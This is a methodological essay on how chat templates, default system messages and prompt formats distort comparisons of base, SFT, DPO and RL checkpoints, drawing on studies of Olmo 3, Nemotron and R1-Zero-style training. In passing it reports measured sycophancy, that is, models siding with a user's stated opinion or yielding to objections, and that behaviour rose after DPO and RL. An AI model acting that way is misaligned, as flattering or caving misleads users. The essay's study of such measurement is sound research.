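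With thinking turned off, the chat templates for the 12B and 31B models still add an empty thinking block before the answer, while those for the 2.3B and 4.5B models don't. The cue for the answer is 14 tokens long in the larger models and 10 in the smaller ones. Adding the empty block to the smaller models' prompts would have made the inputs match, but their instruction tuning didn't include it. Tabacof and Joglekar considered adding it "a larger and less predictable intervention than the difference it removes".

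They therefore kept each size's own template and used it both before and after RL, so the comparison within each size uses a template that is both native and shared. On a score that runs from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract, RL added 0.001 at 2.3B, 0.023 at 4.5B, 0.063 at 12B and 0.078 at 31B. The gain at 2.3B is indistinguishable from zero.

The sellers' opening messages also changed. The 12B model named at least one contract term in 2.4% of them before RL and 35.8% after, and the 31B model did so in 26.0% before and 75.4% after. This is good evidence that the weight changes altered a disposition, at least in the template both checkpoints received, although each size had only one training run.

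The design gives less protection against template effects when we compare gains between sizes. The gain grows most between 4.5B and 12B, by 0.040, which is also where the templates start to differ. Tabacof and Joglekar point out that the architecture changes there too and decline to attribute the jump to size. The template is another possible cause, but probably a minor one. If the empty thinking block just made negotiating easier or harder, it would affect both checkpoints in a pair, and the effect would mostly cancel out. To explain the jump, the block would have to change how much RL helps. Running the 12B pair once without the block would test this.

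Even with the right template, the test prompts were structured slightly differently from the training prompts. During training, the seller's instructions appeared once at the start, and after that only the buyer's messages were added. During evaluation, every turn repeated the instructions, the history and the current offer. Both checkpoints of a pair received this layout, so the comparison is still fair. But if RL produced some behaviors that depend on the training layout, the evaluation could have missed them.

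Such details can change scores substantially. The evaluation software at first removed the seller's written message before the buyer could read it, halved the length of the negotiations and used the wrong sampling settings. Correcting these errors moved some scores by up to about 0.4, roughly five times the largest gain from RL listed above. Tabacof and Joglekar discarded the earlier results and also checked every prompt format before evaluation by converting it to tokens and back.

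### The Olmo 3 case

Native templates are riskier when they differ between the two checkpoints, even if the markers stay the same. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, encountered this problem with Olmo 3 7B Think while studying why language models keep giving the same answer to problems that have several correct ones. One of their tasks is a logic puzzle in which five entities, E1 to E5, must each take a different value from V1 to V5. Facts such as "E1 is not in V2" leave exactly two, four or six valid solutions, and the prompt states that any of them is acceptable.

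Hou and Tang gave 72 of these puzzles to the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints, 32 times each. (The base model produced too few valid answers to include.) For each puzzle, they calculated the share of valid answers that gave the most common solution. A model that always gave the same solution would score 100%. A model that chose at random would score about 57% on puzzles with two solutions and 26% on puzzles with six, because random choices rarely split evenly over 32 attempts.

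This score measures which answers a checkpoint tends to give. When Hou and Tang added facts that left only one solution, all three checkpoints found it more than 99% of the time, whichever solution it was. The checkpoints could therefore reach the less common answers, but without the added facts they usually gave others.

With native templates, the most common solution accounted for 64.4% of valid answers at the SFT checkpoint, 70.2% after DPO and 70.1% after RLVR. The rise from SFT to DPO, calculated from unrounded shares, was 5.9 points (95% interval 2.7 to 9.2). From these results alone, one could easily conclude that preference optimization made the model's answers more uniform, especially since earlier research had found that preference tuning reduces variety.

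But the default system message had changed as well. The SFT template inserts a general message about being an assistant. The DPO and RLVR templates insert one that describes function calling, a way for models to use outside software, and then supplies an empty list of functions. Hou and Tang hadn't written a system message, so each template filled in its default. The puzzle text, the sampling settings and the opening of the thinking block were identical, so someone who compared only the user messages would have found no difference between the two conditions.

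To separate the two changes, they reran the SFT and DPO checkpoints, each with both system messages. They then averaged the shared contrast over the two messages and the template effect over the two checkpoints.

| Comparison | Change in share of most common solution | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT to DPO, each with its own default message | +5.9 points | 2.7 to 9.2 |
| SFT to DPO, same message for both | +1.7 points | −0.8 to 4.2 |
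| SFT's message to DPO's message, same checkpoint | +4.2 points | excludes zero |

The two averages always add up to the native difference, here 5.9 points. About 70% of it goes to the system message and about 30% to the weights, and the weights' share is small enough that it could be due to chance. Hou and Tang concluded that they couldn't attribute the native difference to the weights. They say the result is a reminder that a prompt's format can change how concentrated a model's answers are, and they cite *The Price of Format* (2025), which strips chat templates down step by step to find which parts make open-ended answers less varied.

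A second measure showed the same pattern. Hou and Tang had found that models often give the solution that a systematic search would reach first if it started with the entity that has the fewest options left. They measured the gap between how often answers matched this search and how often answers matched one that went from E1 to E5. From SFT to DPO, the gap grew by 8.3 points with native templates but by only 2.0 points with the same system message (interval −2.2 to 6.3). The message alone widened the gap by about 6 points. The native figure is also less reliable because an audit found enough errors in the automatic reading of answers that its interval could include zero.

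The crossed experiment's interval for the weights reaches 4.2 points, so DPO could still be responsible for most of the native difference. The estimate for the prompt is larger than the one for the weights, but both are uncertain, and Hou and Tang didn't correct the prompt's interval for multiple comparisons. Averaging over the two messages also hides whether DPO mattered more under one than the other.

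The experiment does show that a statistically clear result can still contain this mistake. The native interval was well above zero. Collecting more answers would have narrowed it without making it more informative about DPO, because each new answer would have had the same mismatch in system messages.

The step from DPO to RLVR doesn't have this problem, since both templates insert the same message. The native contrast is therefore also a shared contrast. It was −0.1 points, with an interval that includes zero, so there is no sign that RLVR changed this disposition in this lineage.

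### Comparing the systems as released

The native figures can be defended as correct, since anyone who runs the SFT and DPO checkpoints with their default settings on these puzzles should get roughly 64% and 70%. For someone choosing between the two, that is the relevant comparison, whereas the crossed experiment includes combinations that Ai2 doesn't ship, such as the DPO weights with the SFT message.

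This is a good defence of the measurement, but it limits what one can claim from it. The data support the claim that the DPO checkpoint, as released, gives its most common answer more often, but not the claim that preference optimization made the answers more uniform. A developer who believed the second claim might collect new preference data and retrain the model. Given the results of the crossed experiment, it seems better to try a different system message first, which requires no training.

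The defence also depends on people keeping the defaults. Many applications provide their own system message, and a template that inserts a default only when none is present would then omit the default. The 64% and 70% figures may not apply to such an application. The SFT checkpoint is also an intermediate product that probably has few users apart from researchers, so "the system people use" describes the final release better than the checkpoints before it.

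The sycophancy figures that Yang and colleagues reported for Olmo 3 7B need the same check. The share of answers that sided with the user's stated opinion rose by 2.2 points between SFT and DPO, which is small enough that a new default system message could plausibly have caused it. The share rose by another 11.7 points across the RL step. In the Think lineage, the templates before and after that step insert the same default message, so if Yang and colleagues used those checkpoints and templates, a change in the message can't explain the larger rise.

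## Giving every checkpoint the same format

Hou and Tang could safely give the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 the same system message because both had learned the chat format around it. Including the base model makes the comparison harder. No format is equally familiar to a base model and the checkpoints post-trained from it, so any shared template puts some of them at a disadvantage.

### Which checkpoints each format favours

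Using the later checkpoint's chat template for every checkpoint favours the later checkpoint. It is a good choice when every checkpoint has been through SFT, and it matches what users of the released model receive. But a base model may never have been trained on the template's special tokens.

Plain text favours the base model, but how much depends on the wording. In *Toward Stable and Consistent Evaluation Results*, Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested base models with two plain-text prompts. One told the model that it was an expert and asked it to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The other only added "Problem:" before the question and "Solution:" after it. They tried both prompts with and without worked examples (sample questions with full answers, placed before the real question). The table gives average accuracy in percent over five maths benchmarks and one logic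 benchmark.

| Base model | Instructions | Instructions, worked examples | Problem/Solution | Problem/Solution, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.7 | 22.0 | 13.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 35.6 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |

The same Llama-3.1-8B weights scored eight times as high with the best prompt as with the worst. The Qwen base models could already follow the instructions, and they did worse when the prompt also included worked examples. This may be because the examples had no labels to show where one answer ended and the next question began.

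The best format in the table is part of a method that Luan and colleagues call BOSE, short for Base model Oriented Systematic Evaluation. BOSE combines the light "Problem/Solution" labels with worked examples and a stopping rule. Base models often finish an answer and then make up another question, so the software stops generation as soon as the model writes "Problem:" again. For multiple-choice questions, BOSE puts each option into the text, as in "The capital of China is Beijing" and "The capital of China is Shanghai", and picks the version with the higher probability under the model instead of asking for a letter.

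Luan and colleagues also checked whether better base models lead to better instruct models. They compared the ranking of six Llama base models with the ranking of their instruct versions, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = 4P / (n(n − 1)) − 1

Here n is the number of models and P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. The value is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On CMath, a set of Chinese school maths problems, the rankings agreed on 11 of 15 pairs when the base models received the instructions, and on 14 of 15 with BOSE. Across the six benchmarks, the average correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.78. For 16 checkpoints that Luan and colleagues trained themselves, it rose only from 0.07 to 0.26.

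These results can help in choosing a prompt for a base model, but they don't establish BOSE as a fair shared format, because the instruct models in the comparison kept their usual instructions. The method also requires questions with correct answers. If a base model solves more problems with one prompt than another, that prompt is probably better at bringing out the model's abilities. Dispositions have no correct answers to check against, so if a base model refuses more often with one prompt, that isn't evidence that the prompt measures its disposition more accurately.

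Worked examples cause a further problem in a study of dispositions, because they demonstrate behaviour as well as layout. If the assistant in the examples apologises and changes its answer whenever the user objects, a base model will probably continue the pattern. Leaving out objections helps, but three requests that all get helpful answers still suggest that the next one will too. These patterns are likely to influence a base model more than a chat model, which has already been trained to respond in particular ways.

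Role tags are a compromise because a base model can read them and they still separate the speakers for a chat model prompted without its special tokens. This makes them practical for large comparisons, such as Huang and Cai's study of 741 checkpoints. But a base model's answers after "Assistant:" may partly reflect how the chatbots in its pretraining data behaved. The stopping rule from BOSE also works here, with "User:" as the text that ends the answer.

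### How a chat template fails on a base model

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, by looking it up in a table with one row per token. If a special token never appears in the pretraining text, its row may still hold arbitrary values or zeros when pretraining ends.

*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) uses Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, a family of models that can fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its developers built it from Ministral 3 and gave its two chat markers the vocabulary positions that Ministral used for images and padding. In the 8-billion-parameter base model, the embeddings of both markers are exactly zero because only the later Instruct stage trains them.

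When this base model receives a chat prompt, the tokenizer correctly turns each marker into its special token, so no error appears. But the tokens' zero embeddings give the model no signal of where the user's turn ends. The model still processes the role names as ordinary words, and it writes them out repeatedly in its response. The table shows the effect on its scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | Base, plain problem text | Base, chat template | Instruct, chat template |
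|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 77.4 | 4.9 | 73.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 82.0 | 13.2 | 62.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 34.3 | 9.1 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 64.7 | 78.2 | 93.7 |

When both models receive the chat template, post-training appears to add 69 points on HumanEval. But when the base model received plain text instead, it scored slightly higher than the Instruct model. Qin and colleagues therefore used plain text for the base model in their main results. They argue that its chat scores reflect its lack of training on the chat format and would exaggerate the gains from post-training.

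Non-zero embeddings don't guarantee that a base model can use a format. The 3-billion-parameter Nemotron base model has them, but its HumanEval score fell from 64.6% with plain text to 39.6% with an instruction format. The tags around the thinking block can also cause trouble. The base version of DreamReasoner, another model that Qin and colleagues tested, had not been trained on these tags and repeated them until it reached the token limit.

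Another failure comes at the end of the answer. A chat model learns to produce a special token when it has finished, but a base model usually hasn't learned this and keeps writing. Erkan's *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* gives an example in which a base model correctly works out that a girl has 16 seashells, then repeats the question and answers 8. A program that reads the last number in the output would mark this wrong.

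The same habit could produce a false result in a test of whether a model gives in to users. A base model might defend its answer against the test's objection, then write another objection as the user and give in to that one. A judge who read the whole output could wrongly count this as giving in to the test's objection.

Base models vary in how well they handle chat templates, even within one family. Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish, as described earlier, while the much older and smaller base model Qwen 1.5 0.5B had no trouble with its successor's template. Some developers include instruction data in pretraining, which may explain part of the variation. If a base model's files include a chat template, software can apply it, but the model may still not handle it well.

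A base model that can handle the template may still be less sensitive to it than its instruction-tuned version. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, including Qwen3-8B, and found that the tuned version responded more strongly to special turn markers every time. The comparison had to use token scores instead of finished answers because the base models didn't end their turns.

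### When a chat model loses its usual cues

Giving every checkpoint plain text creates the opposite problem, because the prompt then lacks the markers that came before every answer in a chat model's post-training. Without them, the chat model may continue the text like a document, write the user's next message, or answer in a different style.

Qin and colleagues accidentally created an extreme case when they added the weight changes from Ministral's post-training to the Nemotron base model. The combined model had learned to follow instructions, but only with Ministral's markers. On 20 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, it got stuck in a loop 12 times with Nemotron's template and once with Ministral's. It scored 17.9% with Nemotron's template and 60.8% with Ministral's. The difference is large, although the sample is small.

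The damage is usually harder to notice. If Šekrst had tested OLMo 2 1B only in plain text, DPO would have seemed to barely affect claims of an inner life, even if all the answers were readable.

For benchmark scores, a chat template that the base model can't read tends to make post-training look more effective than it was, and plain text tends to hide some of its effect. For dispositions, the direction of the error depends on the behaviour and the scoring. Counting a base model's gibberish as a rate of zero can make a decrease look like an increase. Suppose a base model would give in to 70% of objections in a format it could read, and SFT reduces this to 50%. With an unreadable shared template, SFT would appear to increase the rate from 0% to 50%.

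### Do base models refuse harmful requests?

Many researchers once assumed that models learned to refuse harmful requests only during fine-tuning. In 2024, interpretability researchers tested this by sending 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

The researchers couldn't prompt all three base models the same way. Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked with its chat template unchanged. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so they changed the role name "model" to "assistant" and added colons after the role names. They gave LLaMA 1 7B plain role tags. Its chat version, Vicuna, normally has a system message about giving "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", but the researchers removed it for the refusal test so that the base model couldn't pick up the behaviour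 from the prompt.

On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random. At least with these prompts, post-training strengthened a tendency to refuse that the base models already had.

The small edit to Gemma's template made the base model's refusals measurable. With the original template, the base model would probably have scored close to zero, and post-training would have seemed to create refusal in Gemma.

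But the edit also introduced the word "assistant", which may have led the model to imitate a chatbot that refuses. Such imitation can't easily explain the result for LLaMA 1, which refused about half of the requests even though nearly all of its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. Still, the 48% rate is specific to the models and prompts tested, and the researchers warned against relying on the exact figure because small changes to a prompt can greatly alter what a base model writes.

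### Tuning a soft prompt for each model

Researchers can train a soft prompt for each model instead of looking for wording that works on every model. A soft prompt is a short sequence of embeddings that don't correspond to any words. Researchers place it before the question and adjust it by training, while the model's weights stay fixed.

Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) propose this as a fairer way to test base models, in a paper with the same title as the blog post with the seashell example. According to Erkan, they train 10 vectors for about 80 steps on the benchmark's training questions, then use them on its test questions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about a minute and a half and adds about 0.0006% to the parameter count.

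A format score recorded whether the answer had the required layout, and a separate knowledge score recorded whether the right answer appeared at all. During tuning, the format score rose to between 90% and 100% while the knowledge score stayed flat. Multiple-choice tasks needed about 40 tuning steps and open-ended tasks about 80.

Soft prompts also left a smaller gap between base and post-trained models than either a plain question or three worked examples did. With the other two methods, many base models scored so close to zero that their ranking was partly alphabetical, because the software broke ties that way.

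This is good evidence that a little tuning can remove a formatting problem without teaching the model many new facts, but it doesn't show that the model's dispositions stay the same. The tuning changed how the models wrote within 80 steps, and a habit such as hedging or apologising might change just as quickly. The model could also pick up whatever behaviour the training answers show. If they never contain a refusal, the soft prompt may teach the model not to refuse.

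*soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance* reports a small experiment that reversed the fine-tuning of TinyLlama's chat version by training a soft prompt to predict ordinary text. The fine-tuned weights stayed the same, but the model behaved as if much of the fine-tuning were gone. Using a soft prompt to study how fine-tuning changed a disposition could therefore remove the effect under study. The experiment had a different training goal from the benchmark method, so it demonstrates a risk but doesn't show what 80 steps on a benchmark would do.

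The resulting comparison may also not count as shared, because each model receives its own vectors and only the tuning procedure and the required answer format are the same. A difference between two checkpoints could come from their weights or from differences between their soft prompts.

Researchers have used soft prompts to study dispositions before. *Soft-prompt Tuning for Large Language Models to Evaluate Bias* (2023) used them to measure social bias in several models and argued that they avoid the human bias in handwritten prompts. It found that the measured biases were generally consistent across tuning datasets. But someone still has to choose those datasets, and agreement among a few of them doesn't show that the untuned model had the same bias. For a study of yielding, it seems safer to tune on neutral questions with no objections in them and measure the yielding rate several times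 during tuning. If the rate keeps changing after the format score levels off, the soft prompt is probably affecting more than the format.

### Screening checkpoints before the comparison

Whatever format researchers choose, they should check that every checkpoint can use it before they measure the disposition. The check should use questions with known answers, in the same layout as the real test. If the real test has an objection in its second turn, the check should also have two turns. The questions should cover several kinds of task. The Nemotron base model scored better on school maths with the chat template than without it, so it would have passed a check made only of maths problems, even though it could hardly write a working program in that format.

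Three rates are worth recording for each checkpoint:

- **Valid answers:** the share of all responses that contain an answer the scoring method can read. The total should include responses that hit the token limit, because leaving them out makes a struggling checkpoint look better.
- **Truncation:** the share of responses that hit the limit. Hou and Tang retried such responses once with the same random seed and a higher limit. They always kept the second response, even if it was worse, and counted it as invalid if it was still unfinished.
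- **Broken text:** the share of responses that are repetitive or meaningless.

Simple automatic checks can miss a lot of broken text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* examined a standard detector that flags very short answers, a word repeated six times in a row, and long runs of one character. In one experiment that altered a model's activations, the detector flagged none of 96 answers, but only 12 of them had no repeated five-word phrases and a reasonable variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 before the alteration. The rest mostly repeated whole phrases, which the detector's rules don't cover. Measuring how predictable the text is doesn't solve this, because repetition is easy to predict. Comparing the answers' word variety with that of the same checkpoint's answers in a format it handles well should catch more of these cases.

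The program that reads the answers needs checking too. Hou and Tang estimated in their audit that their program misread answers from one prompting method 2.8 to 19.5 percentage points more often than answers from another, depending on the model. A person should read a sample of responses from every checkpoint, including those the program rejected.

Researchers should set the pass thresholds before they see any results on the disposition. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep a weak checkpoint that fits the expected trend and drop one that doesn't. Hou and Tang set two thresholds in advance for their logic puzzles, and three checkpoints failed both: the Olmo 3 7B base model and two RL-Zero models, one trained on maths and one on a mixture of tasks. Only 7 to 17% of these checkpoints' responses were valid, and 23 to 67% were still unfinished after the retry.

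A higher token limit wouldn't have fixed all three. In the one with 23% unfinished responses, at least 60% of responses ended without a valid answer. We can't tell from these figures whether the format or the puzzles were too difficult. Running the same puzzles in a "Problem/Solution" layout with worked examples could help us tell which, because a large rise in valid answers would suggest that the format was the problem.

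### How exclusion can bias a trend

Hou and Tang reasonably left out the three checkpoints, since a handful of valid answers would be weak evidence of which solutions a model prefers. But without the base model, we can't tell whether the SFT checkpoint's tendency to favour one solution to each puzzle came from pretraining or SFT. And without the RL-Zero models, the finding that RLVR made no clear difference applies only to RL that comes after SFT and DPO.

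The bias can be worse in a study that averages over several lineages, because the base models that pass a screen are more likely to have seen instructions and chatbot conversations during pretraining, and so may already behave more like assistants. Suppose the true yielding rate is 50% in three base models that pass and 20% in three that fail, and SFT raises it to 60% in all six lineages. The average increase is 25 points across all six, but only 10 points across the three that pass.

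If the researcher drops the three base models but keeps their SFT checkpoints, the two averages describe different groups of models. The answer is still 10 points in this example because every SFT checkpoint has the same rate, but usually the mismatch would distort the result further. It is better to drop each affected lineage entirely and report which ones were dropped.

Keeping a failed checkpoint and counting only its valid answers can still be misleading. If 10% of responses are valid and the model yields in 60% of those, the yielding rate across all responses could be anywhere from 6%, if it yielded in none of the invalid responses, to 96%, if it yielded in all of them. The valid responses may also come mostly from the easiest questions. When two checkpoints both pass but have quite different valid-answer rates, comparing them only on questions that both answered validly reduces this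 problem, but the result then applies only to those questions.

### Why passing a screen isn't enough

A checkpoint that answers factual questions correctly in a format can evidently handle that format, but it may still behave differently than it would in a more familiar one. For example, the Llama 2-Chat model that Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned in plain chat solved almost as many maths problems with the safety message as without it, so the two templates would have looked nearly equivalent on a maths screen. But the model complied with far fewer harmful requests when the message was included.

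A shared format can also push every model towards one kind of answer, so giving them all the same prompt doesn't guarantee a neutral test of what they prefer. Hou and Tang ran a version of their puzzles in which the models had to answer without reasoning, and the prompt already contained the start of the answer, "E1=". The models usually preferred the solution found by starting with the entity that has the fewest options. In this version, that preference fell by 49 to 98 points in the three models where Hou and Tang could estimate it reliably. They point out that having to begin with E1 may favour the solution found by going through the entities in order. The ban on reasoning and a much shorter token limit could also be responsible, and far fewer answers were valid.

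A screen for a disposition should include cases where the expected behaviour is clear. In a test of yielding, some follow-up messages could contain an obvious proof that the model's answer was wrong, and others could just ask it to repeat the answer. A checkpoint that understands the conversation should change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second. If it does the same thing in both, its yielding rate in the main test is weak evidence of how readily it gives in to pressure. A checkpoint that passes can both change and keep its answer in this format, though it may yield more or less often in another.

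## Measuring what reinforcement learning added to a base model

The format problem is worst when RL starts directly from a base model, because no SFT stage has taught the earlier checkpoint the format that RL uses. DeepSeek made this approach popular in 2025 with its R1-Zero model, and many later studies reported large gains in maths. Each gain is the score after RL minus the score before it, and changing the prompt can shift the earlier score by tens of points. Maths accuracy is a capability, not a disposition, but maths problems have known answers, which makes it easier to tell how much of a gain comes from a poorly prompted baseline.

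### One base model with three starting scores

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two maths base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with three prompts. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons inside one pair of tags and answers inside another. The Qwen template uses chat markers and a system message that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a LaTeX box. The third prompt was the question alone. The models always chose the most probable next token and could write up to 3,000 tokens.

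Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model with RL, separately under each template. With a suitable set of training questions, all three versions reached an average accuracy of about 40% over five maths benchmarks. The table gives the averages in percent.

| Template | 7B model before RL | 1.5B model before RL | 1.5B model after RL | Apparent gain for the 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.0 | 7.9 | about 40 | about 32 points |
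| Qwen | 26.5 | 24.2 | about 40 | about 16 points |
| None | 38.2 | 33.1 | about 40 | about 7 points |

The 7B model solved almost no problems in the R1 template, but the same weights averaged 38.2% when given only the question. For the 1.5B model, RL seems to have added between 7 and 32 points, depending on the template. Each of these gains is calculated correctly, and each is a shared contrast because it compares the model before and after RL in the same template.

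The native contrast is about 7 points when the base model receives the bare question and the trained model receives the R1 template. This is the sum of a shared contrast of +32 points, with both models using the R1 template, and a template effect of −25 points on the base model. Most of the gain from RL in the R1 template therefore offset the base model's loss from using that template.

Liu and colleagues describe this as a template destroying an ability that RL then reconstructs. "Destroying" is a little strong, because the template doesn't change the weights and the ability returns when the template is removed. But RL starts from how the model performs with the template, so much of the training goes into recovering performance that the model already had in another format. The similar final scores fit this explanation but don't prove it, because an average over five benchmarks doesn't show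 whether RL restored the old ways of solving problems or taught new ones.

The effect of the training questions also depended on the template. In the R1 template, which suited the model badly, training on a narrow set of questions gave a lower final score than training on a broad set. In the Qwen template, training on GSM8K gave the best final score, even though its school problems are much easier than the test questions. Liu and colleagues infer that RL in a suitable template mostly reinforces correct reasoning the model can already do, and that easy questions are enough for this. A researcher who used only the R1 template might conclude that RL always needs broad training data.

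Leaving out the template isn't a general solution. The Llama and DeepSeek base models in the same study were more likely to answer a question rather than continue the text when given the R1 template. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 pretraining data included questions and answers joined into continuous text.

### Giving the base model the RL model's prompt

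Other researchers use the RL model's prompt for both checkpoints because they consider it fairer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used either the prompt from RL training or the benchmark's default prompt. They left out the worked examples common in tests of base models because the examples could affect the reasoning. With this design, a difference in prompts can't explain a difference in scores. With these prompts, however, the base models often produced unformatted or nonsensical responses.

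Yue and colleagues tested whether RL lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. They concluded that RL made correct answers more frequent without adding new reasoning abilities.

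An unfamiliar prompt affects these two results quite differently. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the base model solves a problem on 5% of attempts in a format that suits it, and the RL prompt halves that rate to 2.5%. With one attempt, the base model loses half its score. With 128 attempts, its score falls only from 99.9% to 96%. The RL prompt can therefore greatly exaggerate RL's advantage at one attempt. It matters much less at 128 attempts, and it still works against the base model there, so it can't explain the finding that base models overtake RL models. Extra attempts stop helping if the template reduces the success rate to practically zero, as the R1 template may have done for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on many problems.

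Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, reached a similar conclusion by following individual questions. In four comparisons with matched answer formats, RL raised accuracy by 1.7 to 14.7 points. Whenever a model newly answered a question correctly after RL, its base model had solved that question at least once in 200 attempts.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of the prompt. With a shared base-model prompt, the models kept 41.4–50.0% of the performance measured in their native formats. Li and colleagues concluded that formatting explains part of RL's gain but not all. Sharing a prompt probably doesn't correct cleanly for formatting, because the base model's prompt may be unfamiliar to the RL model. Some of the lost performance could be a real improvement that appears only in the format the RL model trained on.

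The same-prompt baseline measures how much the weight updates changed performance in a particular format. For the 1.5B Qwen model in the R1 template, the gain is 32 points. This doesn't show that RL gave the model 32 points' worth of mathematical ability, because most of that performance was available without training. Supporting that claim would require comparing the trained model with the base model in a format that elicits the base model's existing ability.

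### Understated baselines in published results

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, argued that this problem affected several well-known results. They compared the base-model scores in seven RL papers with scores from Qwen's own releases and from a standardized study of many models. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the same base models. In several cases, the model scored lower after RL than the base model had in the other evaluations. Likely causes included unsuitable answer formats, poor parsing of answers, low token limits and the absence of worked examples.

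One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, which reported that RL improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B even when the rewards were random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, started at about 49% and rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones, to about 70% and 78%. Chandak and colleagues cite a baseline of 64.3% for the same model, which would reduce the gains to about 6 and 14 points.

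The template could account for all of this discrepancy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the same model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the Qwen template and 69.0% with only the question. Training with random rewards raised the model's score almost to the level it had reached untrained with no template.

But subtracting a baseline score in one evaluation from a final score in another doesn't validly measure RL's effect either. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reader objected that a better evaluation might add 15 points to every model, including the trained one, and leave the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should ideally test all the models in one reliable setup, but said that as far as they knew the papers hadn't released their trained checkpoints. They defended the narrower point that if changing the evaluation settings can raise accuracy as much as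 RL does, it isn't clear that RL improved reasoning. The reader accepted this and concluded that the papers provided too little evidence for their claims, which is a weaker criticism than calling the claims false. This seems right to me, since the essay shows that the gains are uncertain but doesn't remeasure them.

The low baseline also leaves open why random rewards helped at all. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews several competing explanations, including contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that if strong maths skills were the reason, random rewards should also help on a benchmark the model has never seen. According to *Checking the Checkers*, only correct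 rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark, but the studies differ in their prompts and models, and the question is still open.

In another of the criticised results, from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 72.8%. To find out how much of this gain came from a change of format, they ran RL again with a reward for any answer the scoring program could read, whether or not it was correct. That version reached 65.4%, so rewarding readable answers alone produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained.

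The base model usually didn't give the correct answer anywhere in its response. Wang, Yang and colleagues checked whether the scoring program was missing correct answers written in the wrong place by asking another language model whether each response contained the correct answer. This gave the base model an accuracy of 35.8%, almost identical to the scoring program's 36.0%. About 40% of the base model's responses ended in repetition, and many of them may never have reached a result. A more lenient scoring program can't recover an answer that the model didn't write, but a better prompt might lead the model to write it.

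Wang, Yang and colleagues also put the single training problem, with a solution, into the base model's prompt as a worked example. The 7B model scored 51.0% without the example, 75.4% with it and 79.2% after RL on the same problem. The score after RL was therefore 28.2 points higher than the base model's score with the plain prompt, but only 3.8 points higher than its score with the example. For the 1.5B model, the example raised the score to only 59.0%, compared with 72.8% after RL.

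### Looking for each checkpoint's best prompt

Chandak and colleagues argue that if RL improves reasoning, it should at least do better than prompting, which costs almost nothing. Taken to its conclusion, this means comparing the two checkpoints at their best:

best-template contrast = max over t of m(B,t) − max over t of m(A,t)

This comparison measures what RL added that prompting couldn't. It is stricter than the same-prompt baseline because it excludes gains that a different prompt would have brought out of the base model.

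In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt the same but wrote the first two tokens of the response for the base model, Olmo 3 7B. When its responses started with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version after RL. RL raised the probability of this opening from about 14% to about 65%, so a large part of its effect seems to have been to make the model start its answers in a way that already worked for the base model.

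The RL model scored 75% without a chosen opening, so that may not be its best score. The result also doesn't hold for every model, since Wang, Dravid and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. They studied RL that starts directly from a base model, which may work differently from RL after SFT and DPO.

Searching for the best prompt also causes problems. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the Spurious Rewards team, responds to the concern about prompts, though it doesn't mention the essay by Chandak and colleagues. It reports that the team's RL results held with several prompts. The team also found that putting meaningless placeholder text before the question raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder text beat every established prompt the team tried, and the gain was nearly as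 large as the gain from random rewards.

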